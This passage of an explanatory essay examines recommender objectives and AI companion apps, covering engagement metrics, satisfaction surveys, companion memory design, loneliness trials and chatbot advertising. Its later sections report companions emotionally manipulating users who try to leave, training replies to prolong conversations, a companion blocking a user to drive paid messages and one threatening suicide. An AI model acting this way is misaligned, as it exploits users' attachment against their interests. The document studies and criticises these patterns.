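where $x(t)$ describes the user at time $t$, $u(t)$ is the recommendation, $A$ captures how the user would change without it, and $B$ captures its effect.

Suppose Ruth wants to play a song with eight chords and can play four of them cleanly. Each week she forgets a tenth of what she knows, so $A$ is 0.9, and each lesson adds two chords. After one lesson she is at 0.9 × 4 + 2 = 5.6, after two at 7.0 and after three at 8.3, so the system can plan to have her ready in three weeks. If she skips the second week, she slips back to 5.0, and the system revises the plan to have her ready in week five.

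The system plans several steps ahead, weighing the remaining distance to the target against the downside of recommending too much. It offers Ruth a ranked list of next steps and leaves the choice to her. After she picks one, the system updates its estimate of her state and plans again.

This objective suits a companion recommender better than retention does, because a visit counts only if it brings the user closer to the goal. Unlike a system that maximises return visits, which has no end point, this one is finished once Ruth can play the song, unless she sets another target.

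Schaffter and colleagues offer a framework, with education as their worked example, but the values its equations need are hard to measure. A video platform can record that Ruth opened a lesson but not whether she practised on her instrument. The equations work for any target, whoever sets it, so a school could choose the target for its pupils, and a platform could use the same method to change what Ruth wants.

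### A return visit, whatever the reason

The main objection to long-term optimisation is that the $r$ in the formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for returning. Ruth may return because the last lesson helped her, because opening the app has become a habit, or because a message warned her that she was about to lose a 40-day practice streak and she felt guilty. If each of these brings her back with probability 0.7, the formula gives them the same value. A system that learns from return visits will use whichever is easiest to produce, and a message that makes her feel guilty is much easier to produce than a good lesson.

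Maystre and colleagues treat a listener's decision to return to a show as a sign of enjoyment. That is reasonable for podcasts, which people can drop without consequences, but less so for an app that sends reminders or a chatbot trained to prolong conversations.

Researchers often say the goal is satisfaction but measure engagement. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the observation that someone who clicks on a video may not be satisfied after watching it. It trains a model to infer users' hidden satisfaction and adds this to a short-video recommender. It then presents a rise of about 7% in viewing time as evidence that the recommendations had improved, but viewing time would also have risen if the system had become harder to stop using.

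### Adding what people say they want

Defenders of long-term optimisation reply that engineers can change what counts as a reward. A platform can ask people whether a visit was worthwhile, or what they are trying to achieve, and train the recommender on their answers.

Counting only satisfying visits can still favor streak reminders, because the formula multiplies the value of each visit by the expected number of visits. Suppose Ruth would call 30% of her visits satisfying if the platform showed her solos, and would return after each visit with probability 0.5. Her total would be 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60. Streak reminders might satisfy her on only 10% of visits but bring her back with probability 0.9, for a higher total of 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1.00. The formula therefore also has to subtract the visits she regrets. If she regrets 10% of her visits with solos and 30% with reminders, the totals become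 0.40 and −2.00, so solos have the higher total.

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou has used users' answers to a satisfaction question in a live ranking model. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a one-tap question at the bottom of the screen, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so the platform gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

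These answers would have almost no effect if Kuaishou mixed them with its data on clicks and watch time. Li and colleagues instead train a separate part of the model on the answers alone. The main ranking model still learns from behaviour, but it also receives information from the separate part. An extra term in its training pushes it to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't.

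In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, with 5.1% of traffic, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both parts, and Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by 0.04%. The platform lost no engagement by taking users' satisfaction into account, which makes the method easy for a company to adopt. But the test can't show what the system would do if satisfying people meant that they watched less.

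The question is also narrow. It can appear after seven seconds of viewing, and Li and colleagues designed it to capture people's immediate experience of the current video, not their long-term interests or values. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may still be satisfied with every clip. The researchers validated the questionnaire by checking that satisfied users also showed more positive behaviour than usual on the same videos. This confirms that the answers are informative, but it doesn't test them in the cases that matter most to critics, where people keep watching things they would rather not.

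*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later project built on this model, went back to measuring success by engagement. It corrects for bias in the data that such models use to estimate satisfaction. In a seven-day live test, it improved results even when added to Kuaishou's questionnaire-based model. But the test's "user satisfaction metrics" were retention, time in the app, viewing, and actions such as likes and comments, and didn't include users' own answers.

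Stated goals have been tested less than satisfaction surveys. *ALLY*, a presentation on assistive recommendation (Christakopoulou, 2024), describes an interface that shows people named journeys, such as "Learn the guitar", and lets them choose one to explore further. In a live experiment, it increased the number of engaged users by 2.63% and overall engagement by 0.04%. Choosing a journey gives the system more information about what someone wants than clicking on a single video. But none of the reported results measures whether anyone learned the guitar, and Christakopoulou lists assessing users' progress as an open question for companion recommenders.

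Platforms could ask people directly about their progress. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender for research, notes that readers can be surveyed on whether a system has helped them explore, understand and develop their interests. The team that built the recommender found little or no published research that followed users' experience of recommenders over time, or established how long a change takes to have an effect and how long the effect lasts.

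## The case for an assistant that becomes a companion

A control system could bring Ruth to her eight-chord song without her feeling anything for the system. Defenders of AI companions think her feelings would help. They argue that an assistant that knows Ruth can tell a lazy week from a week in which she has fallen out with her sister and respond differently, and that she will take its advice more readily if she trusts it. It is also available at two in the morning, at little or no cost, when her friends are asleep and she has no therapist to call.

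Research on human relationships gives this argument some support. Bickmore and Picard cite many studies of psychotherapy in which patients did better when they had a good working alliance with their therapist, meaning that the two trusted each other and agreed on the goals and the work. These are only correlations, and patients may like their therapists more because they are getting better. But the findings gave researchers a reason to test whether software could form a similar alliance.

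### What companionship consists of

A relationship that resembles companionship has five parts: continuity between conversations, responsiveness, growing self-disclosure, a stable character, and contact that the system starts. Continuity depends on memory, which has its own design problems. The other four come largely from the instructions that developers or users give the language model.

Responsiveness is the user's sense that the other party pays attention and understands. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured it as "feeling heard". They built a companion, Jessie, and a formal assistant, both on GPT-4. They instructed Jessie to give caring, friendly replies without too much enthusiasm, and the assistant to give concise replies about the task, without emotion. After 15 minutes, users rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie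 and 25 with the assistant.

Self-disclosure has to come from the user, but a designer can encourage it. Guo, He and Quan cite a three-week study in which people told a chatbot more when it shared things about itself. The technique is awkward because a chatbot has no personal history to share, and Suleyman's rules would forbid much of this sharing.

To have a stable character, a companion must first avoid contradicting itself. In an early version of Jessie, De Freitas and colleagues gave the model the last 40 messages, so that if it said it owned a dog, it would still say so later in the conversation. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people in close relationships with chatbots and interviewed 13. Some wrote detailed instructions for their companion's personality, while others preferred to let a character emerge over months of conversation. Several kept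 documents outside the chat that recorded who the companion was and what the two had done together. Some wanted more than agreeableness and counted the first time the companion "called them out" as a milestone.

If the user sent nothing for two minutes, Jessie asked whether they were still there or asked a question about the current topic. Other systems open each session by referring to the last one. Not everyone wants the system to start contact. In Guo and colleagues' interviews, one daily user of a companion app said they had turned off its unprompted messages.

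### What to remember and when to mention it

Jessie's memory was a single summary of the user, limited to 200 words. GPT-4 updated it after every ten messages from the user and dropped whatever seemed least relevant. This takes little compute, but 200 words can't hold much about a person. A common alternative is to store past conversations and search them at each turn for passages relevant to the user's latest message.

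An assistant that retrieves the right memory must still decide whether to mention it. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. Participants liked being remembered. One was pleased when her companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. But while she was happily singing karaoke, the same companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. In another user's role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

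The researchers turned these complaints into a procedure, Reconsider, which instructs the model to put each remembered item through five checks:

1. Is it still true, and is it about the right person?
2. Does the user permit this use of it?
3. Would the reply be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to use it now?
5. Does it support the conclusion the model would draw from it?

The model then ignores the item, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it, or asks first.

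Suppose Ruth told her assistant last month about a quarrel with her sister, and now wants a song to play at a family party. The assistant could silently leave out duets for sisters. If she asks what upset her last month, it should tell her. If it isn't sure whether the quarrel is relevant, it could ask whether it should take anything about the party into account, without mentioning the quarrel, since asking about it would bring it up. If she has told the assistant to drop the subject, it should ignore the quarrel altogether. Guo and colleagues treat even silent use of such information as requiring permission.

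The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios with five language models, and had two other models compare its replies with those from a much shorter prompt. One judge picked Reconsider in 37% of pairs and the short prompt in 21%. The other picked Reconsider in 51% and the short prompt in 28%. The remaining pairs were ties. Much of the advantage may have come from general advice on conversation in Reconsider's longer prompt. When the researchers gave that advice to both sides, using two of the five models, Reconsider's lead fell from 20 points or more to between 6 and 8.

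Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. In one scenario, a user was losing sleep over "that thing". The assistant had two obvious explanations on record, a late project and a lease renewal, but named neither and asked the user to explain. No human users have judged the replies, so the interviews are the more valuable part of this work. They suggest that a companion needs to detect when a fact is out of date. One user, for example, thought a week was long enough for it to remember a bad mood.

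### A relationship stored as data

Some designs keep a record of the relationship as well as remembered facts. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a design that stores, for each user, past turns, an estimate of the user's preferences, a list of shared references, a trust score between 0 and 1, and a count of turns.

The preference estimate is a moving average. After each turn, the system keeps 80% of the old estimate and takes 20% from the topic of the new message. If Ruth's estimate is entirely about guitars and she then talks about work for ten turns, the share for guitars falls to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

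The system retrieves memories by multiplying each one's importance, recency and relevance to the current message. Importance and recency each shrink by 2% per turn, so an ordinary memory loses half its weight in about 17 turns and has 13% left after 50. If Ruth mentioned her small hands in the first session, that fact would soon need to be several times as relevant as a new remark to be retrieved at all, even though it is still true.

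The trust score $\tau$ changes after each message according to

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.04\,e, \qquad e = 0.7 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{\ell}{30},\,1\right) + 0.3\,m$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the message in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $m$ is 1 if the message mentions a shared reference and 0 otherwise. The system caps the score at 1. Suppose Ruth starts at 0, and that she and the assistant have a private name, "the campfire song", for the first piece she learned.

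| Ruth's message | Tokens | Shared reference | $e$ | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an easy song | 15 | No | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| Explains that she wants to play at a party | 30 | No | 0.70 | 0.042 |
| Describes at length how the campfire song went | 45 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.082 |
| Complains at length that the assistant taught her a wrong chord and that she no longer believes what it tells her | 60 | No | 0.70 | 0.110 |

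When Ruth says she has lost trust in the assistant, its trust score rises by as much as it does after her message about the party. The score also doesn't fall if she stays away for a year. It is a setting that controls how the system behaves towards her, and Cochinescu states explicitly that it doesn't measure her trust.

The system uses the score, together with the number of turns, to divide its spare effort among users. Everyone gets a guaranteed basic service. Anything above that, such as unprompted messages and longer replies, goes in proportion to

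$$g = \tau\left(1 - e^{-d/12}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of turns and this $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In Cochinescu's example, a user with 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.77, while a newcomer with 4 turns and a score of 0.1 has 0.03. If they share eight unprompted messages with a third user whose weight is 0.25, the regular gets six, the third user two and the newcomer none.

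Cochinescu argues for favouring some users over others because people won't feel they matter to a system that treats everyone identically. This is a hypothesis, and the tests used simulated relationships rather than people. In the first version, material from the relationship pulled replies off topic, a problem similar to the one Guo and colleagues' interviewees described. The design also has the unfortunate effect of encouraging users to type longer messages to get more of the system's attention. Cochinescu rules out allocating attention to maximise engagement, but a company could use the formula without that rule.

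### How the relationships form

Many people who end up with a companion were not looking for one. None of the 13 people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to find romance. They had been using general assistants for job applications, advice about work or creative writing. In some cases the assistant started the romance by suddenly referring to the user as its wife or husband. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, likewise describes relationships that began by accident.

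These people chose to talk about their relationships, so we can't use their accounts to estimate how often someone who starts using an assistant for help with a job application ends up in a romantic relationship with it. When this happens, the company has to decide how its assistant should treat the user.

In studies that follow people from the first conversation, the relationship develops unevenly. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students who talked to InteLLA, a voice agent with memory, for about five minutes a day over ten days. The students rated each session on seven-point scales. Only their comfort with self-disclosure rose reliably, by about 0.7 points from the first session to the last. Familiarity and the sense of being remembered barely changed.

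The quality of a conversation had the strongest link to how much students enjoyed it, but no detectable link to the next day's ratings. When students felt better remembered, they were more comfortable disclosing things in the next session, and sessions with more disclosure were more enjoyable. Once disclosure was accounted for, feeling remembered had almost no remaining link to later enjoyment.

Ratings also changed suddenly. Sumida and colleagues counted a crash when a rating dropped unusually far between sessions (more than one standard deviation below the average change), and a surge when it rose unusually far. Of 28 surges in enjoyment, 21 lasted, but enjoyment recovered after only 11 of 21 crashes. One student recalled that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again. After that, the student treated the sessions as speaking practice.

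Memory didn't make people like the model any more in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, so better memory may not build closer relationships. A possible explanation is that feeling remembered is partly a result of liking the agent, since students who had enjoyed one session felt better remembered in the next. One of the two questions behind the students' rating of how well they were remembered also covered whether the agent "understands me", which is not quite the same as memory.

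Users also bring their own expectations. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already had AI companions and had them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had grown significantly closer. Some of what feels like a bond with a particular companion may therefore be a habit that the user can carry to another.

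### A month with an exercise coach

Later work on relational agents builds on an experiment by Bickmore and Picard. They recruited 101 people who wanted to exercise more and randomly assigned them to three groups for 30 days. All three groups recorded their activity and received educational material. Two also talked with Laura, an animated exercise adviser, for about ten minutes a day. Both of these groups received the same coaching, but with one of them Laura also chatted, joked, expressed sympathy and referred to earlier conversations.

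People liked the social version of Laura more than the plain one. On day 27 they rated their bond with the social version at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the plain version, and on day 30 they rated how much they liked her at 5.21, compared with 4.61. When the last session offered a choice of farewells, 69% told the social Laura that they would miss her, compared with 35% for the plain one. Three people pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

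But all three groups exercised more during the month, with no significant differences between them, and less afterwards. Among the least active participants, those who talked to either version of Laura reached 30 minutes of activity on 5.7 days in the final week, compared with 3.4 days for those who had no adviser. Daily conversation may have helped them, but the study detected no added benefit from Laura's social behaviour.

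Bickmore and Picard suggest that liking the coach may not be enough. The social version of Laura scored higher for bond, but not for agreement on goals or tasks, which are also part of a working alliance. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on exercise.

### Fifteen minutes of being heard

Conversation with an assistant may itself relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale, randomly assigned each person to one activity for 15 minutes, and then asked them to rate it again.

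| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness by about as much as the human did. The drop in loneliness with YouTube was not statistically significant, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The human was a stranger on a site for paid online tasks, typing into a chat window, which is a low standard for human company. The researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants for failing a confusing check question, although the results held with those participants included.

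In a second experiment, which lasted a week, Jessie's 314 users felt less lonely after their session on each of the seven days, with an average fall from 36.6 to 30.7. The fall was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. A comparison group of 362 people, who only answered the questions, also became less lonely over the week. The gap between the groups didn't widen, so there was no sign that the relief from each session accumulated.

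In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, the researchers compared Jessie with the formal assistant and with a chatbot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that feeling heard explains much of the difference, and more of it than how competently the chatbot held a conversation. This is plausible, but Jessie also had a human name and a warmer style, and the experiment didn't separate their effects from the effect of feeling heard.

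These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and most participants were not very lonely to begin with. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, accurately describes the relief from loneliness as "momentary" and calls the work the first rigorous causal evidence of it.

Momentary relief can still matter a great deal at a bad moment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, but if even a few of them are right, support at any hour has a serious benefit. The same paper notes that a human friend may also offer a way into a wider circle of people. Bickmore and Picard imagined an agent that could help with this by contacting the user's best friend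 after a run of setbacks at work and arranging an outing.

### Getting people to keep practising

Some help works only if people continue using it. *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people need about 160 hours of meditation to see clinically significant improvements in distress and life satisfaction. It also cites a study of 26 popular meditation apps in which about 95% of active users stopped within a month.

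The researchers' own app asks users about their mood and goals, offers a conversation about how they are feeling and how past sessions went, and then writes a guided meditation for them. The researchers tested it against a version with the same interface that chose ready-made scripts by goal alone. All 62 participants followed the same course for the first two weeks. For the next two, 29 had the personalised version and 33 the ready-made one, and they could meditate as often or as little as they liked, with no effect on their pay.

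People with the personalised version meditated 0.94 times a day on average, compared with 0.40 times for the others. If sessions last ten minutes and people keep up these rates, the first group would reach 160 hours in just under three years and the second in about six and a half. The personalised group also improved more on a mindfulness questionnaire. Changes in mood, anxiety and sleep didn't differ significantly between the groups.

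This trial supports the claim that knowing a person makes help better, or at least makes people use it more. It is weaker evidence for companionship, because the app combined memory, conversation and a choice of technique and session length, and we can't tell from the trial which of them mattered. In an earlier lab test with 13 people, adding the conversation to an already personalised script made no significant difference. An advocate of matching could fairly credit the result to well-matched meditations. The participants were also unusually committed, because the researchers had left out 24 people who didn't finish enough of the introductory course.

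Laura's friendliness made people fonder of the coach but no more active. The meditation app, which was not designed to act as a friend, got people to practise more. On this evidence, the case is stronger for a system that uses information about its user than for one that its user loves, except where the user needs company.

### Whether the benefits outlast the novelty

Most of these trials were short, and people's enjoyment of something new may wear off. The loneliness experiments lasted between 15 minutes and a week, and the comparison between meditation apps lasted two weeks. Laura's users found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, although the scripts varied from day to day, and a few said that this made them less motivated to exercise. De Freitas and colleagues cite a later study in which people found a simpler chatbot less enjoyable and more predictable over time.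 *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that many posters described declining satisfaction but were generally reluctant to delete their companions.

Defenders reply that Laura's repetition came from scripted dialogue, a problem that language models have largely overcome. They can also point out that Jessie's effect held steady after the first day, and that users of the personalised meditation app practised as often at the end of the two weeks as at the beginning. Lee and colleagues interviewed people whose relationships with their companions had lasted much longer, ten months on average and 28 months at most, though people who had lost interest were unlikely to volunteer.

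De Freitas also argues that temporary relief from loneliness can be worthwhile. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, he writes that society is doing so badly on loneliness that it should "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all". People value a phone call from a friend even though it doesn't cure loneliness either.

This is a good answer to the objection that the benefit is only novelty, but sessions that help on the day could still do harm over a year, for instance by making it easier not to call anyone. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only for the reverse, that people who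 felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbots, neither result establishes how the chatbots affected them.

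## The case that companies exploit the relationship

Critics of the AI companion industry can accept that companionship comforts people. They object that a company makes money only while a user stays, whether or not she benefits, so it has a reason to deepen her attachment even at her expense. The researchers who ran Jessie, the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments, had no such reason because they earned nothing when people kept talking to it. A user may also find the company's pressure hard to notice, because it comes from something she is fond of. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes a theoretical version of this case, arguing that AI companions can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design.

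### What a user is worth to the company

With small changes, the earlier formula for the value of future visits gives the value of a customer. Suppose Ruth pays a monthly fee $F$ and sends $m$ messages a month. Each message earns the company $a$ in advertising and costs it $c$ in computing. If she stays for another month with probability $r$, the company can expect a total profit from her of

$$\frac{F + (a - c)\,m}{1 - r}$$

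Ruth becoming less lonely or better at the guitar affects this profit only if it changes how much she writes or how long she stays.

A company's incentives depend on how it makes money. If it charges a flat fee and shows no advertising, every extra message costs it money, so its ideal customer seldom writes and never cancels. Gyms have the same incentive. If it shows advertising and charges no fee, it wants the user to write a lot, provided that a message earns more than it costs. An app that gives users a few free messages a day and sells them more also profits from long conversations. A commission on purchases would give the company an interest in what the user buys as well. Her shopping agent picked the laptop that suited her best, but the company that owns the agent might prefer the one that paid the highest commission.

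### Advertising inside the assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026. By the end of August, its advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, the ads were available in 89 countries, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

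*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses an ad. A language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. What users reveal about themselves therefore has commercial value. If Ruth has told an assistant about her small hands, her job and her bad week, it could match ads to her much better than a shop that has only the words "beginner guitar".

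OpenAI has also started testing sponsored agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September. After clicking an ad, a user can chat with an agent that a business has paid for.

Other companies have made different choices about ads, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compared in May 2026. Microsoft placed ads apart from its assistant's answers. Google allowed ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries in its search results. Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads.

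OpenAI promises that ads are labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, that they don't influence those answers, and that advertisers can't see users' private conversations. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that users of the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Some outside evidence supports the claim of separation. In a study reported by Search Engine Land, ads appeared on 26% of commercial prompts, and fewer than 4% of the advertisers were also cited.

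Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ChatGPT ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so they were about a third lower when that income was $20,000 higher. This doesn't establish that OpenAI selects people by income.

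Keeping recommendations separate from advertising depends on the company's restraint, because a language model will often promote a product if its operator asks it to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently nudged. The paper's own finding is that a short request from the user for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models, though users have to know to ask for one.

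Some chatbots also share information about conversations with other companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots while sending them a sensitive prompt. Fifteen passed the conversation's web address or identifier to outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable text from the conversation to an analytics service.

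Advertising also pays for free access to a good model, which users want. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), limiting ads makes answers less cluttered but leaves the provider with less money to improve them. In the cases the paper plots, mild limits always left users better off than no limit, while strict limits did so only where ads badly degraded the service. OpenAI now has a financial reason to want long and revealing conversations, but none of this evidence shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers.

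### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

A company can also build its commercial interest into a chatbot's replies. Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, published a method for doing this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

The researchers needed a large number of replies marked as engaging or not. Paying people to mark them would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from users' behaviour. For reply number $i$ in a conversation, the label was

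$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sent at least } K \text{ more messages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $K = 1$, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all. A second type of label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one.

Irvine and colleagues used millions of these examples to train a reward model, a smaller model that estimates how likely a reply is to be engaging, given the conversation so far. When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts four replies and the reward model scores them. The app then shows the reply with the highest score, without changing the chatbot itself.

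Suppose Ruth writes that she is going to practise now. One draft reply says "Have fun!" and another says "Wait, which song? I had an idea about that." If people usually leave after the first and answer the second, the reward model will score the second higher, and Ruth will see that one. Under the first type of label, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, and a graceful goodbye is nearly always the last reply. The method can therefore teach a system to delay people who are trying to leave, even if no one at the company asked for that.

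Irvine and colleagues report that their approach made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The 30% is a relative gain, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have remained after a month, 13 did. The two figures also come from different versions of the system. The researchers compared three reward models over 30 days, using a separate group of new users for each:

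| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that people disliked retained twice as many additional users, although their conversations were hardly any longer.

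The chatbot in these tests was primitive by today's standards, but the same labels would work with a newer one. Irvine and colleagues treat longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment, but people may also talk longer because the chatbot makes it awkward to leave.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps announced they were leaving before they left, which gives an app a chance to change their minds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) presents an audit of how apps use that chance, followed by experiments on how people react.

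For the audit, the researchers held 1,200 short conversations with chatbots, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were emotionally manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025).

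The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Chai had the lowest rate even though it had published a method for training on engagement two years earlier. The audit can't show whether these replies come from such training, from developers' instructions, or from the fiction and dialogue that language models learn from.

The researchers then tested the tactics in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The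 table combines the results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by force | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
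| Complains that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3% of manipulative replies, but the experiments did not test it. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which is the source of the widely quoted finding of up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. The multiple is so large because people who got a friendly farewell sent almost nothing. This reply added between three and four messages, about 17 words in total, and a little over a minute to the conversation.

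Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people kept talking. People became curious when the chatbot hinted at something more. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which fits short rebukes such as "weirdo...". In a sample of people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, some of them taking care not to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

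The second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the effect of the hint. People who saw it were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell (68 out of 100 compared with 52, after a long conversation), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 compared with 58). The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a bond.

These results are good evidence that people will stay in a conversation without expecting to enjoy it more, which undermines the use of conversation length as a measure of satisfaction. They are weaker evidence of harm. The friendly farewell closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative replies called for an answer, so politeness may explain part of the difference. A minute's delay is trivial if it happens once. It matters more if it happens every night to someone who should be asleep, but the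 experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether it does.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied relationships that had lasted for months. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between about 18 and 25. Thirteen also took part in a diary study, sharing excerpts from their chats. Most used companion apps, but several were in relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

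Many of the participants' companions asked for care. When one student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, even after she swore that she did. Several companions kept conversations going by asking a new question after every reply.

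In one participant's case, this behaviour was directly tied to revenue. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more.

One woman reported that her AI companion had become possessive and criticised her clothes. When she tried to end the relationship, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had created the companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. Its behaviour may have come more from that character than from the company's wish to keep a customer, although the company still let it send the threat.

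Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Such patterns predate chatbots and include a pop-up that expresses disappointment when someone declines an offer and a cartoon character that urges a child to tap a button.

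The definition sensibly doesn't require intent to deceive, since outsiders can rarely prove it. But applying the definition requires judging what is good for the user, which isn't always clear from the wording of a message. For example, as one participant left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear about his day that night, which a friend might also say.

A study of 16 people can show that these behaviours occur on several platforms and how they feel to users, but not how common they are. Even if Chen and Hiniker had picked their participants at random, one suicide threat among 16 people would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 30%. They instead recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their relationships, and the participants chose which chats to share. The interviews also contain kinder examples. One companion told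 a lonely student that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

The audit provides proper rates, which the interviews lack, but only for scripted conversations with strangers. The interviews partly make up for this by covering real attachments.

### Whether wanting lasting customers is enough

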